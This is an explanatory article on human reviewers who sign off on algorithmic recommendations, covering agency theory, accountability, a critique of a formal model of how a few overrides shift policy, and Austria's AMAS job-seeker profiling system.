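# Human reviewers of algorithmic recommendations: their power and accountability

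## Who decides when an algorithm recommends

In human review of algorithmic recommendations, software proposes a decision about a person, and an employee or official looks at the proposal before it takes effect. Employment services, child-welfare agencies, courts, lenders, insurers and immigration authorities use versions of it. Many people call the reviewer a "human in the loop", though *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) uses the phrase more broadly, for any design that builds human oversight or intervention into an automated decision system at strategic points.

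In an invented case, a woman of 52 who has lost her job in a hotel laundry asks the public employment office to pay for a six-month bookkeeping course. The office's software uses her age, schooling, work history and district to calculate a 35 per cent chance that the course would lead her to a job within a year. The office pays for courses at 40 per cent or above, so the adviser's screen shows "refuse". He can sign the refusal or change it to "approve" before signing.

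The leadership of the employment agency is the strategic decision-maker, the person or body that chooses an algorithm, sets its goals and puts it into use. It bought the software, chose "a job within a year" as the outcome to predict and set the threshold at 40 per cent. Elsewhere a legislature or a company's management may fill this role. The supplier, a software firm, built the score and made smaller choices, such as which former clients' records to use and how to treat gaps in a work history. The adviser is the reviewer. The word "refuse" on his screen is the recommendation, and he overrides it if he ticks "approve". The woman is the person affected, and she may never learn that a score existed. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024), from a group at the University of Vienna, named the two deciding roles, though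 its term for the reviewer is "practical decision-maker".

The adviser's signature alone is weak evidence of his power. Wagner and colleagues ask which options reviewers get, what data they see and whether they have enough time. An adviser who has four minutes and sees only a single percentage has the same formal authority as one who has an hour and the whole file, but he is much less likely to be able to use it.

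Monitoring and appeal are easy to confuse with this safeguard. In monitoring, people watch a running system and step in when something looks wrong, but don't approve each case themselves (a human "on" or "over" the loop). A team at the agency might notice that the software turns down women over fifty unusually often. It could then change the rule for future applicants, but that would not help the women already refused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that oversight from above scales well but detects harm to individuals late. An appeal also comes after the decision, and only if the person affected starts one. Dutch administration had both prior checks and later remedies well before algorithms became a concern. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes municipal social services where legal staff checked welfare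 workers' decisions in advance and citizens could object afterwards through a separate procedure.

### Why a reviewer may depart from the recommendation

The agency's leadership cannot interview every job-seeker, so it delegates. Economists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that does the work the agent. According to Eisenhardt's *Agency Theory* (1989), delegation becomes a problem when the two have conflicting goals and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing.

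Principals usually control agents by monitoring their conduct or rewarding results, but neither works well for the adviser. The leadership can count how often he overrides the algorithm, but that number doesn't show what the woman told him. Results arrive a year later and depend on whether local firms are hiring. Eisenhardt notes that the more uncertain an outcome is, the more it costs to make the agent bear the risk. And if the adviser signs the refusal, nobody finds out whether the course would have worked.

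Eisenhardt reports the sociologist Charles Perrow's complaint that the theory is one-sided because it neglects the ways principals may exploit the people who work for them. A similar problem arises when the theory is applied to review, because an analyst who takes the principal's goals as the standard will count an override that frustrates them as a failure, even if the goals were bad.

A reviewer and a strategic decision-maker can differ in what they know, what they value and what they personally stand to lose from a decision. If the woman mentions that her cousin's accounting firm will hire her as soon as she has the certificate, the adviser has private information, which is something he knows about the case that is missing from the software's data. That gives him good reason to override. But the records may contain something he doesn't know. Perhaps most people from her district who took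 this course were still out of work a year later, while he remembers the two who did well. If he overrides because of those two, he replaces better evidence with worse, though to him this probably feels much like overriding because of the job offer.

Values are harder to sort into good and bad. The leadership wants as many jobs as possible for its budget. The adviser may think that someone who spent ten years nursing a parent deserves a course even if it is unlikely to lead to a job. If the legislature set up the service to help people with poor prospects, his override may serve that purpose better than the 40 per cent line does. If a colleague prefers applicants who are polite and well dressed, her overrides serve only her own purpose.

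Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models the trade-off between knowledge and values. A principal sees a prediction, then either acts on it or hands the case to an agent, who has more information but may have a different threshold for acting. Handing over the case benefits the principal only if the agent's information can change the decision and the principal would decide the same way with the same information.

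Suppose the employment office's leadership pays from 40 per cent, while a generous adviser would pay from 25. If a conversation with an applicant who scores 35 moves the estimate to either 20 or 70, the adviser refuses at 20 and approves at 70, exactly as the leadership would. His generosity does no damage, and his knowledge helps. If the conversation reveals less and moves the estimate only to 30 or 38, he approves in both cases. The leadership would refuse in both, so by its own standard it would do better to let the software refuse automatically. Xu measures the quality of a decision by the principal's payoff, which here means the leadership's. If 25 per cent is the fairer line, the same overrides are an improvement. The model also assumes that both parties fully know each other's preferences and how good the agent's information is, which is not true of any real agency.

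The adviser can agree with one click, but to override he has to write a page of reasons and get a supervisor's approval. If the course then fails, the file will show that he went against the score. The cost of disagreement is whatever a reviewer personally risks or spends by overriding. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) assumes that the reviewer suffers a loss from any mistake and an additional loss from a mistake that departs from the recommendation. In the simplest case, every mistake is a loss of 1, and a mistake made against the recommendation adds an extra loss of *d*. If *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, his average loss is *p* when he follows it and (1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) when he overrides it. He therefore overrides only when *p* is greater than (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*), which is one half when there is no extra loss and two thirds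 when *d* = 1.

So an adviser who is 60 per cent sure that the refusal is a mistake, because he half believes in the cousin's offer, will sign it anyway. The paperwork also stops him from acting on a weak hunch, which is an argument for having some. Rewards can also encourage or discourage checking. He has a reason to telephone the cousin if the agency judges advisers by whether their clients are still in work two years later, but a bonus for every filled course place gives him a reason to approve without asking her anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists as one of its oversight principles that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where an employer measures throughput.

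Reviewers can also misjudge the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. For example, the adviser has the cousin's letter in front of him but still treats the 35 per cent as decisive. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than the person's own judgement. An adviser who once saw a badly wrong score may ignore the score from then on.

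Outside observers can't easily tell these explanations apart. An adviser who accepts 98 out of 100 recommendations may have excellent software, be subject to automation bias, or want to avoid writing pages of reasons for disagreeing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies incentives as a key cause of over-reliance, because they often give people no reason to spend effort on checking. If that is right, warning reviewers about automation bias will do little while agreeing remains easier than disagreeing.

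### From the front desk to the system's designers

Officials had power over individual cases long before software gave them recommendations. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. These public employees deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion to choose between outcomes within the rules and pressures that apply. Lipsky argued that they make policy, because their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. For example, if most advisers turn down applicants over fifty, the agency has a policy against such applicants, even if there is no such rule in its statute.

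Managers cannot remove this discretion just by writing rules. Many situations are too complicated for a set of instructions, and the public wants officials to respond to particular circumstances as well as to be impartial. Adding rules may not help, because staff who cannot apply them all have to choose which to apply. Lipsky also expected managers, who want results that match the agency's objectives, to come into conflict with front-line staff, who want to get through their caseload safely and keep their autonomy. In one of his examples, the US Veterans Administration barred its hospitals from treating outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors apparently listed patients as awaiting admission when they had no plan to admit them. Those listings fell sharply once the administration openly allowed outpatient care.

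Lipsky thought that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to machines. Two decades later Bovens and Zouridis described Dutch agencies that had largely done so. Officials in the student grants department once knew many of their applicants and had great freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department decided, after seeing a student arrive by car, that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials still formally assessed each application, but in practice they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal.

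A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who entered data from forms replaced the officials. A person considered an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the next stage, which they call a system-level bureaucracy, staff no longer handle individual cases.

On their account, discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decide what a vague term in a statute will mean in code. The designers of the student grants system, for instance, coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected.

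Bovens and Zouridis limit the claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. They also think the change comes more easily where the law has an if-then form. A predictive score does not need a law of that kind, and Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea of system-level bureaucracy to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions. In the invented employment office, the adviser keeps some discretion, but much of it now lies in the choice of the 40 per cent line and in how the supplier treats gaps in a work history.

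### Answering for the decision

Bovens and Zouridis asked to whom the designers are accountable. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's frequent use for good conduct in general. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible. They can be informal, such as public embarrassment, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still prompt a parliament to put pressure on a minister.

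This excludes some practices that agencies like to present as accountability. Publishing the software's code is transparency, and becomes part of accountability only when a forum examines the code and can demand an explanation. Instructing advisers to follow the score is control exercised before they decide. The forum does not have to be the actor's principal. It can be the adviser's supervisor, but it can also be a court that reviews the refusal and never delegated anything to him.

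Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, which depends on whose conduct made the difference. If the adviser signs whatever appears on the screen, the 40 per cent line made the difference, and another adviser with the same habit would have signed the same refusal. If he had the cousin's letter and ignored it, his own conduct made the difference. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who treats assigning causality as one task within accountability, alongside establishing facts, judging the reasons given and sanctioning misconduct. A forum may misjudge who or what caused the outcome, or call the wrong person to explain it.

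Legal liability is narrower, because it covers only a duty under law to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept that organisations can be liable in civil and administrative law, so a court can hold an agency liable without working out which official did what. The woman could therefore win compensation without anyone explaining why the threshold was set at 40 per cent, and a parliamentary committee could force out the agency's director over that threshold even if nobody was liable to her.

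It is difficult to identify which actor to hold to account when several people contributed, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. The adviser can point to the score, the leadership to the adviser's signature, and the supplier to the specification in its contract. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a whole, start with the person at the top, pick any member, or judge each person by what he or she contributed. Bovens considers the last approach the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to know who contributed what.

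A badly informed forum can fail to identify who is responsible, and it can also make the person it judges behave worse. *Over-Accountability*, by Stephenson and Gersen, analyses situations in which this happens because a rational principal with imperfect information rewards bad actions. The adviser's supervisor could easily be in that position. She sees the courses he approved that did not lead to work, but not the people he turned down who would have found work. If she judges him on what she sees, the safest thing for him to do is sign every refusal.

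## A model of how a few overrides change a policy

In a poster paper at a machine-learning workshop in Vienna in July 2024, Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that an agency can lose control of its own policy even if it lets its advisers override only a few recommendations in every hundred. The paper contains a formal model and three small experiments, and the model is more convincing than the experiments. They had public employment services in mind, so the invented applicant for a bookkeeping course fits the model without changes.

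### From circumstances to outcome

The model follows a person from one moment to a later one. Her state, *S*, is everything true of her at the first moment. The software receives part of *S* as observed features, *X*, such as her age, schooling and work history. The rest, *H*, is not in the data. It includes her cousin's job offer and anything the law forbids the software to process, such as her race.

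The algorithm uses *X* to calculate a prediction (a 35 per cent chance of a job) and turns it into a recommendation (refuse). The adviser sees both, along with some of *H*, and chooses the decision that takes effect. The jobseeker's state at the later moment, in work or out of it, depends on that decision and on her starting state. Changes in the law would matter too, but Tschiatschek and colleagues leave them out for simplicity.

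Everything the adviser can add to the software's work comes from *H*, which is also the source of much of the harm he can do. He may deliberately consider the job offer, or he may be influenced by her race without realizing it.

The strategic decision-maker enters earlier, when it picks an algorithm *A* from those available. It picks the one with the highest value of

*F*(*A*) = *g*(*A*) + Σ *w*ₘ *ρ*ₘ(*A*)

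Here *g*(*A*) measures how well the algorithm does its main task, for example how accurately it predicts who will find work. Each *ρ*ₘ is a statistic about the population, such as the change in unemployment among women, and represents something the strategic decision-maker values. The weight *w*ₘ is the importance of that statistic relative to the others and to the main task.

Suppose an agency is choosing between two programs. The first gets 60 per cent of course participants into work but leaves a gap of 10 points between men and women. The second gets 57 per cent into work with a gap of 2 points. If the agency subtracts half a point for each point of the gap, the first program scores 60 − 5 = 55 and the second scores 57 − 1 = 56, so it buys the second. If it subtracts a quarter of a point instead, the scores are 57.5 and 56.5, and it buys the first.

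In both calculations the agency scores only the software. But advisers change some of the decisions before applicants receive them, so the final decisions may have a different score.

### Choosing an algorithm without counting the reviewers

Observation 1 in the paper is that, if nothing constrains the reviewers, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the values that the decisions realise. Tschiatschek and colleagues rightly call this straightforward, since a reviewer who can change any recommendation can follow any policy, including the opposite of the recommended one.

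That concerns only what reviewers could do. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) analyses influence in the other direction and finds that an algorithm can steer a human judge to some extent, even if it can affect the decision only through its recommendations. If the two disagree about the ideal decision and the judge responds strategically, the disagreement alone makes both the information that passes between them and the final decision coarser. The analysis assumes that the algorithm has all the judge's information and possibly more. An adviser who has a letter that the software has never processed is probably harder to steer.

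Observation 2 shows that even when reviewers may alter at most a fraction *ε* of the recommendations, a strategic decision-maker who ignores the reviewers can pick the wrong algorithm by the decision-maker's own standard. The proof constructs a case in which this happens.

Suppose the agency wants to train everyone who would otherwise stay unemployed, and cares only about accuracy, so that all the weights are zero. Algorithm 1 is right in 80 cases out of 100 and algorithm 2 in 78. Advisers may change 5 decisions in 100. They can spot algorithm 2's errors, perhaps because it misreads foreign certificates that they can see on paper, but algorithm 1's errors look plausible to them. They therefore correct 5 of algorithm 2's 22 errors, which raises its accuracy to 83 per cent, while algorithm 1 stays at 80. An agency that compares only the original 80 and 78 buys algorithm 1, and its decisions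 are three points less accurate than they would have been with algorithm 2. The same happens whenever algorithm 1's lead is smaller than the share of cases in which advisers can correct algorithm 2.

The proof needs only one such case to exist, and its result depends entirely on the assumption about which errors advisers can spot. The proof doesn't show how often real reviewers are in that position. If they overrode five of algorithm 1's decisions at random, they would on average spoil four right ones and correct one wrong one, leaving 77 right decisions.

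Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a model that explains more. In it, a person either accepts a recommendation or solves the case herself, which takes effort. A right decision adds 1 to her score and a wrong one subtracts 1. If she never errs when she works alone, but the effort subtracts 0.5, she should accept whenever the algorithm is at least 75 per cent confident. Below that threshold she solves the case herself, so the algorithm's accuracy makes no difference. A designer could therefore give up accuracy on those cases to gain some on the cases she accepts.

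This proved difficult to exploit. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for such a partnership on four real datasets, two on credit and one each on reoffending and hospital deaths. The expected payoff, calculated from the classifier's own confidence, rose in most tests, but the payoff based on whether decisions were actually right or wrong fell on all four datasets with both types of classifier. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the datasets found better classifiers for two of the four, but the gains were below 0.01. The human partner was hypothetical, like the advisers in Observation 2.

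At least one attempt with real workers has succeeded. Alibaba's software recommends box sizes to warehouse staff, who sometimes choose a different box. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations that staff were more likely than not to overrule. Departures from the advice fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

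#### Planning for the worst reviewers

A strategic decision-maker rarely knows in advance what its reviewers will do. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that it could choose the algorithm with the best worst case. An algorithm's worst case is the lowest *F* of any policy that reviewers could produce by overriding it within their limits.

This rule doesn't help in the worked example. If advisers may change any 5 decisions in 100, at worst they change five correct ones, which leaves algorithm 1 with 75 correct decisions and algorithm 2 with 73. An agency following the rule would choose algorithm 1, which Observation 2 shows to be a mistake. The rule protects the agency against bad reviewers but doesn't account for what good ones could contribute. If a trial had shown that advisers override algorithm 2 only when it is wrong, but might override algorithm 1 at any time, the worst case would be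 78 for algorithm 2 and 75 for algorithm 1, and the agency would choose algorithm 2. The agency therefore has to study its advisers before it can get much out of the rule.

A planner may not need to know why reviewers depart from the software's advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a reviewer who follows the advice some of the time and otherwise falls back on earlier practice. If she follows it at least 90 per cent of the time, the advice that works best when she departs at random in the other 10 per cent is also a best choice when she departs in the most damaging way. To calculate this advice in their basic model, a planner needs that percentage and a description of the earlier practice.

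Their model also covers sequences of decisions, where a few overrides can do much more damage. In a single round, changing 5 per cent of decisions moves accuracy by at most five percentage points. But a doctor's software might recommend a new treatment and then the right follow-up. The doctor starts the treatment, then returns to an old habit that harms patients on the new treatment. In one of their numerical examples, the old practice is worth 0.50 and full adherence 0.55, but a doctor who follows each piece of advice 90 per cent of the time gets about 0.46, which is worse than having no software. They prove that for any level of adherence short of complete, there are cases in which the loss is arbitrarily large.

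### Three experiments on housing records

Tschiatschek and colleagues used the Boston housing data to measure the effect of overrides because, they explain, most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals. The housing data has 506 records with 13 features each. Every record describes a census tract, as CMU Statistics' *Boston Housing and fairness assessment* points out, so the data includes no applicants. The classifier predicted whether house prices in a tract were above or below the median. The property-tax rate and a feature labeled "proportion of blacks by town" served as sensitive attributes, which should not influence the decision.

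The training procedure subtracts a penalty for each sensitive attribute. To calculate it, the procedure adds up the differences from the attribute's mean for the records that get a positive decision, divides by the total number of records and takes the absolute value. If four applicants are 30, 40, 50 and 60 years old, the mean is 45. Approving the two youngest gives differences of −15 and −5, so the penalty is 20/4 = 5. Approving the youngest and the oldest gives a penalty of zero, even though it excludes everyone in between. The strategic decision-maker intended weights of 0.5 for the first attribute and 0.25 for the second.

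The first experiment replaces the reviewer with a second classifier that has different weights. Tschiatschek and colleagues looked for all the weightings whose decisions would differ from the intended ones in no more than 1 per cent of records, or five decisions, and found a wide range. They interpret this to mean that allowing a few overrides blurs the strategic decision-maker's intent and shifts some of the decision-maker's power to the reviewer.

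The finding is at least as consistent with the weights mattering very little on these data, since a reviewer with quite different values would change only five decisions. Changing five decisions out of 506 can move a penalty by only about 1 per cent of the attribute's largest distance from its mean. A stronger test of the reviewers' power would have measured the most damage they could do with five overrides.

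The experiment reveals a problem with holding reviewers to account. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that an agency could infer an adviser's values from his decisions and compare them with its own. But if many different values lead to almost the same decisions, the agency will often be unable to tell which values he holds.

In the second experiment, the simulated reviewer is always right. It changes randomly chosen recommendations to match the true label. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the fairness statistics get worse as the number of corrections grows. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute this to bias in the data, since the true labels are related to the sensitive attributes. Something similar could happen at the employment office. If local firms have long avoided hiring women over fifty, an adviser who perfectly predicts whom they will hire will send few such women on courses, and a policy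 meant to help these women will fail because his predictions are accurate.

The statistics also varied a lot between runs with the same number of corrections. Two offices with the same override rate could therefore have very different effects on a policy.

The third experiment compares using a single policy for everyone with having each reviewer handle one part of the population. Tschiatschek and colleagues divided the records into two groups by the first sensitive attribute, trained on 80 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. Lower penalties are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

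| Strategy | Penalty, attribute 1 | Penalty, attribute 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, optimised for the whole population | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Local reviewers correct some decisions to match the true label | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Local reviewers optimise the intended goals within their own group | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that the single policy offers the best trade-off, but their figures don't support this. Reviewers who optimise within their own group are more accurate and do better on the first attribute, which carries twice the weight of the second. With the intended weights, the combined penalty is about 4.2 for the single policy and 3.9 for these reviewers. These differences are close to the standard errors, so the table probably can't be used to rank the two.

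The labels divide the records at the median, so guessing is right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.45 is worse than guessing, which makes this classifier a poor substitute for software that an agency might buy.

The data are also faulty. According to *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, from the fairness-assessment toolkit Fairlearn, the column for the first attribute contains 1000(*b* − 0.63)², where *b* is the proportion of Black residents, rather than the proportion itself. The experiment divided the population at a value of 50. If it used the column as it stands, the group below 50 consists of towns that are roughly 41 to 85 per cent Black, and the other group includes both towns with no Black residents (396.9) and towns where everyone is Black (136.9). Fairlearn strongly discourages using these data for predictive modelling, and the maintainers of scikit-learn, a widely used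 machine-learning library, give a similar warning in *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*.

The three experiments had no human participants, and no later study seems to have tested the model on real reviewers. The simulated reviewers face no penalty for disagreeing, though most real ones do. Related research suggests that real overrides can make decisions worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) report an online prediction task with 292 participants, in which human involvement made people more willing to use an algorithm but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

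Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode the software 71 per cent of the time. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6 per cent overall, but raised profits for products whose sales were still growing. The software had little sales history for such products, so the merchants may well have had better information.

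### Why good local decisions can miss a population-wide goal

The weak table does not undermine the argument that the third experiment was supposed to illustrate, because the argument rests on arithmetic. Suppose the employment agency wants women and men to have the same chance of a course, and each of its two districts has one adviser. The northern district has 80 women and 20 men, and its adviser approves 20 per cent of each, or 16 women and 4 men. The southern district has 20 women and 80 men, and its adviser approves 60 per cent of each, or 12 women and 48 men. Although each adviser approves women and men at the same rate, 28 per cent of women across the agency get a course, compared with 52 per cent of men.

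A supervisor who examined either adviser's files would find nothing wrong. The gap appears only in the combined figures, and only because the districts differ in both their approval rates and their mix of men and women. It would disappear if both advisers approved 40 per cent, or if both districts had as many women as men.

Researchers have proved the general point for federated learning, a technique in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that neither fair local models nor a fair global model guarantees the other. It also sets an upper limit on unfairness across the whole population, based on the unfairness within each group and how much the groups differ. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that a disparity can remain even if every party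 uses the best available method to remove its own. So an agency that wants equality within districts and across the country has to aim for both. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) treats them as separate constraints on one optimisation problem.

A single adviser can produce such a gap. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) constructs an annotator who treats people with the same features alike, whatever their group, but whose decisions still differ between the groups overall. This can happen because the features are more common in one group. If an adviser approves everyone with a school certificate and nobody without one, and more men than women have certificates, he will approve more men.

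People also seem to think less about the group as a whole when they see one case at a time. In *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments in which 3,509 participants selected members for groups and teams. Participants who made a single selection were less likely than those who made several together to choose a candidate whose gender would make the group more diverse. Reviewers nearly always work on single cases, so they may fail to meet a goal for the whole population even if they know and agree with it.

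Tschiatschek and colleagues propose showing reviewers running statistics on all reviewers' decisions, with suggestions on how to take them into account. This would close the gap in the example. But if the northern adviser learns that women are behind, he can help only by approving some he would otherwise refuse, so an applicant's chances would depend on how many women the agency had turned down before her.

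Another option is to give the two tasks to different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this arrangement for software that evaluates applicants' videos. One team looks for problems with individual applicants, such as a dialect that the speech recognition handles badly. A second team watches for shifts in suitability ratings between groups. The teams report their findings to each other and to compliance staff, who judge whether a reported issue is one of fairness. In the example of the two districts, the second team would notice the gap, and the agency's leadership could change the approval rates without asking either adviser to treat anyone differently because of her sex.

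### Different explanations for leaders and reviewers

Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish four things that people may need explained. E1 is the prediction and E2 is the recommendation. E3 adds the reviewer, so it covers the decision that takes effect. E4 adds the change in society that these decisions will probably cause.

Most existing methods deal with E1 and E2. LIME and SHAP, for instance, estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, so the adviser could use them to find out that the applicant's age lowered her score. But he still wouldn't know whether the leadership wants him to compensate for that.

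To understand E3, the leadership needs to know which recommendations its advisers change and what information they rely on. Much of that information is private, so this is hard to provide. The leadership could at least see the range of results that the advisers could produce within their limits, including the worst. The advisers also need to know what the leadership values. Even an adviser who could predict perfectly who will find work would make mistakes if he assumed employment was the only goal and the leadership also wanted certain groups to improve their qualifications. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest giving reviewers sample cases in which the leadership would expect an override. That seems more useful to a busy adviser than a list of values.

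E4 requires forecasts. The leadership might use projected employment in each age group under different patterns of overriding to choose its software. Advisers need the forecasts too, because decisions that are sensible today can have bad effects later. If advisers refuse courses to applicants over fifty because few of them have found work, fewer people over fifty will be qualified next year, and the next set of records will make the refusals look even more justified.

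The paper's experiments do not test any of this. The simulated reviewers receive no explanations, and a single round of decisions cannot show long-term effects. There is also some reason for doubt, because in an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), which Tschiatschek and colleagues cite, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not these were correct. Those explanations concerned the software's output. An explanation of the leadership's goals might work differently, but someone would have to test that.

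The framework also takes the strategic decision-maker's values as given. Whether those values should prevail over the reviewer's is a question for political theory. In practice, an agency may also be unable to state its values. To address this, Tschiatschek and colleagues propose interviewing the leadership, turning the answers into a formula for *F*, and revising the formula until the leadership accepts it.

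Even an agency with a clear formula may buy software that follows a different one. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) compares two versions of a language model on decisions that affect a company's stakeholders. The base version favoured shareholders, while the version its developer had trained to follow instructions favoured customers and employees. A company that hadn't measured this could not know which preference it had adopted. If reviewers often overrode the software, the company might accuse them of ignoring its values when they were restoring them.

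## Austria's job-seeker algorithm and the advisers' final say

In late 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began testing a system of the kind that Tschiatschek and colleagues later modelled. The AMS advises unemployed people and pays for courses and other measures that might get them back into work. Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, dates the idea for the system to around 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for these measures and a debate began about how to target the spending.

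From 2016 the AMS developed the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, or AMAS, which calculated a person's chances of finding work. All advisers would have had to use it from 1 January 2021. Austria's data protection authority stopped it a few months earlier, and for the next five years the authority and the AMS argued over whether the advisers or the software would have made the decisions.

### Three groups and two thresholds

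The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, lists the data AMAS used: age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case. The software used these to calculate a short-term and a long-term probability for each person, then sorted people by the results. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the rules from published documents.

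| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high prospects | More than a 66 per cent chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, because the AMS expected these people to find work anyway |
| B, medium prospects | Everyone else | The most |
| C, low prospects | Less than a 25 per cent chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Less, with an outside organisation taking over their supervision |

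Sources disagree about what support group C could get. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that its members would get no support measures from the AMS itself. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade news site, 90 to 95 per cent of the measures stayed open to them, but expensive specialised training did not.

AMAS used logistic regression, which adds up a coefficient for each attribute and converts the sum into a probability. In the example model published by Synthesis, the AMS's contractor, being a woman lowered the sum by 0.14. If a man had a 67 per cent chance in the short-term model, a woman with an otherwise identical record would have had about 64 per cent. He would be placed in group A and she in group B, where she would get more support. Near the lower threshold, a similar deduction could move her into group C and reduce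 her support. Care responsibilities counted only for women because, the AMS said, they barely affected men's job prospects. It defended such deductions as reflecting the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

The AMS leadership wanted to direct money to group B because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of groups A and C. Austria's Court of Auditors described AMAS as a project to increase efficiency. At first that meant helping more people with a budget that wasn't growing, but the labour ministry later hoped to save on staff and resources too. The AMS also claimed that the software was more objective than its advisers, whose assessments had tended to be more pessimistic. Allhutter and colleagues suggest instead that this pessimism may be deliberate caution by advisers who worry about overlooking someone at risk of long-term unemployment.

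### What the AMS asked of its advisers

Allhutter and colleagues analysed eight documents, including technical papers from Synthesis and the AMS's answers to official inquiries. They did not interview advisers, because the AMS had not yet settled how it would use the system. Their study is therefore good evidence of what the AMS expected of its advisers, but weaker evidence of what advisers would have done.

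The AMS told advisers that AMAS was an assistance system and that they remained responsible for the decision. They were to correct its weaknesses by considering what it left out, such as a client's motivation, soft skills and social contacts. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also lists addiction, debts and housing among the omissions. An Austrian adviser was meant to consider facts like the cousin's job offer in the invented case.

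The adviser had to discuss the calculated result with the client in an interview and tell her which factors had influenced it most. He could then assign her to a different group, but had to explain why. If she disagreed with his assessment, he had to record that in the agreement setting out her support.

All this took time, but consultations at the AMS were already short, caseloads were heavy, and AMAS was meant to speed things up. An adviser who changed the group had more to explain than one who accepted it, so the extra work fell on advisers who did what the AMS said it wanted. Allhutter and colleagues also point out that advisers had no way of knowing when a prediction was wrong. The crudeness of the model partly made up for this. It divided education into three levels and all occupations into production or services, so an adviser who had read a client's CV knew much more about her qualifications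 than the model took into account.

The AMS's guideline made the result a starting point for the conversation, although Synthesis, the contractor, called it a "second opinion" and warned against letting it become the first. An adviser who sees "group C" before meeting the client gets the algorithm's opinion before he can form his own.

The adviser's final say also helped the AMS legally. European data protection law puts special limits on decisions that software makes alone, and Allhutter and colleagues, citing Lopez, argue that Austria's Equal Treatment Act allowed the model to use gender only because it merely supported a human decision. The AMS could rely on the adviser's authority under both laws even if the adviser never used it.

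### How much there was to correct

The AMS published precision figures of 80 to 91 per cent for groups A and C, but none for group B. Precision is the share of people placed in a group who belong there. It does not count people who belong in the group but were placed in another.

Allhutter and colleagues show that the same precision can go with very different numbers of errors. Suppose that 30 out of 100 job-seekers belong in group A. If the software puts 30 people there and is right about 24, its precision is 80 per cent and it makes 12 errors, because it wrongly includes six people and misses six who belong. If it puts only 10 people there and is right about 8, its precision is still 80 per cent, but it makes 24 errors, because it wrongly includes two people and misses 22 who belong.

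Achterhold and colleagues tested the published model on data about young job-seekers in Vienna, comparing its predictions with whether people found work. It misclassified more than 30 per cent of the job-seekers, an error rate the researchers consider too high for practical use. It also tended to put women wrongly into the group with high prospects, although critics of the 0.14 deduction had feared that it would rate women too low. Both problems are possible because the deduction lowers a woman's score only relative to that of a man with the same record, and the lowered score can still overestimate her chance of finding work.

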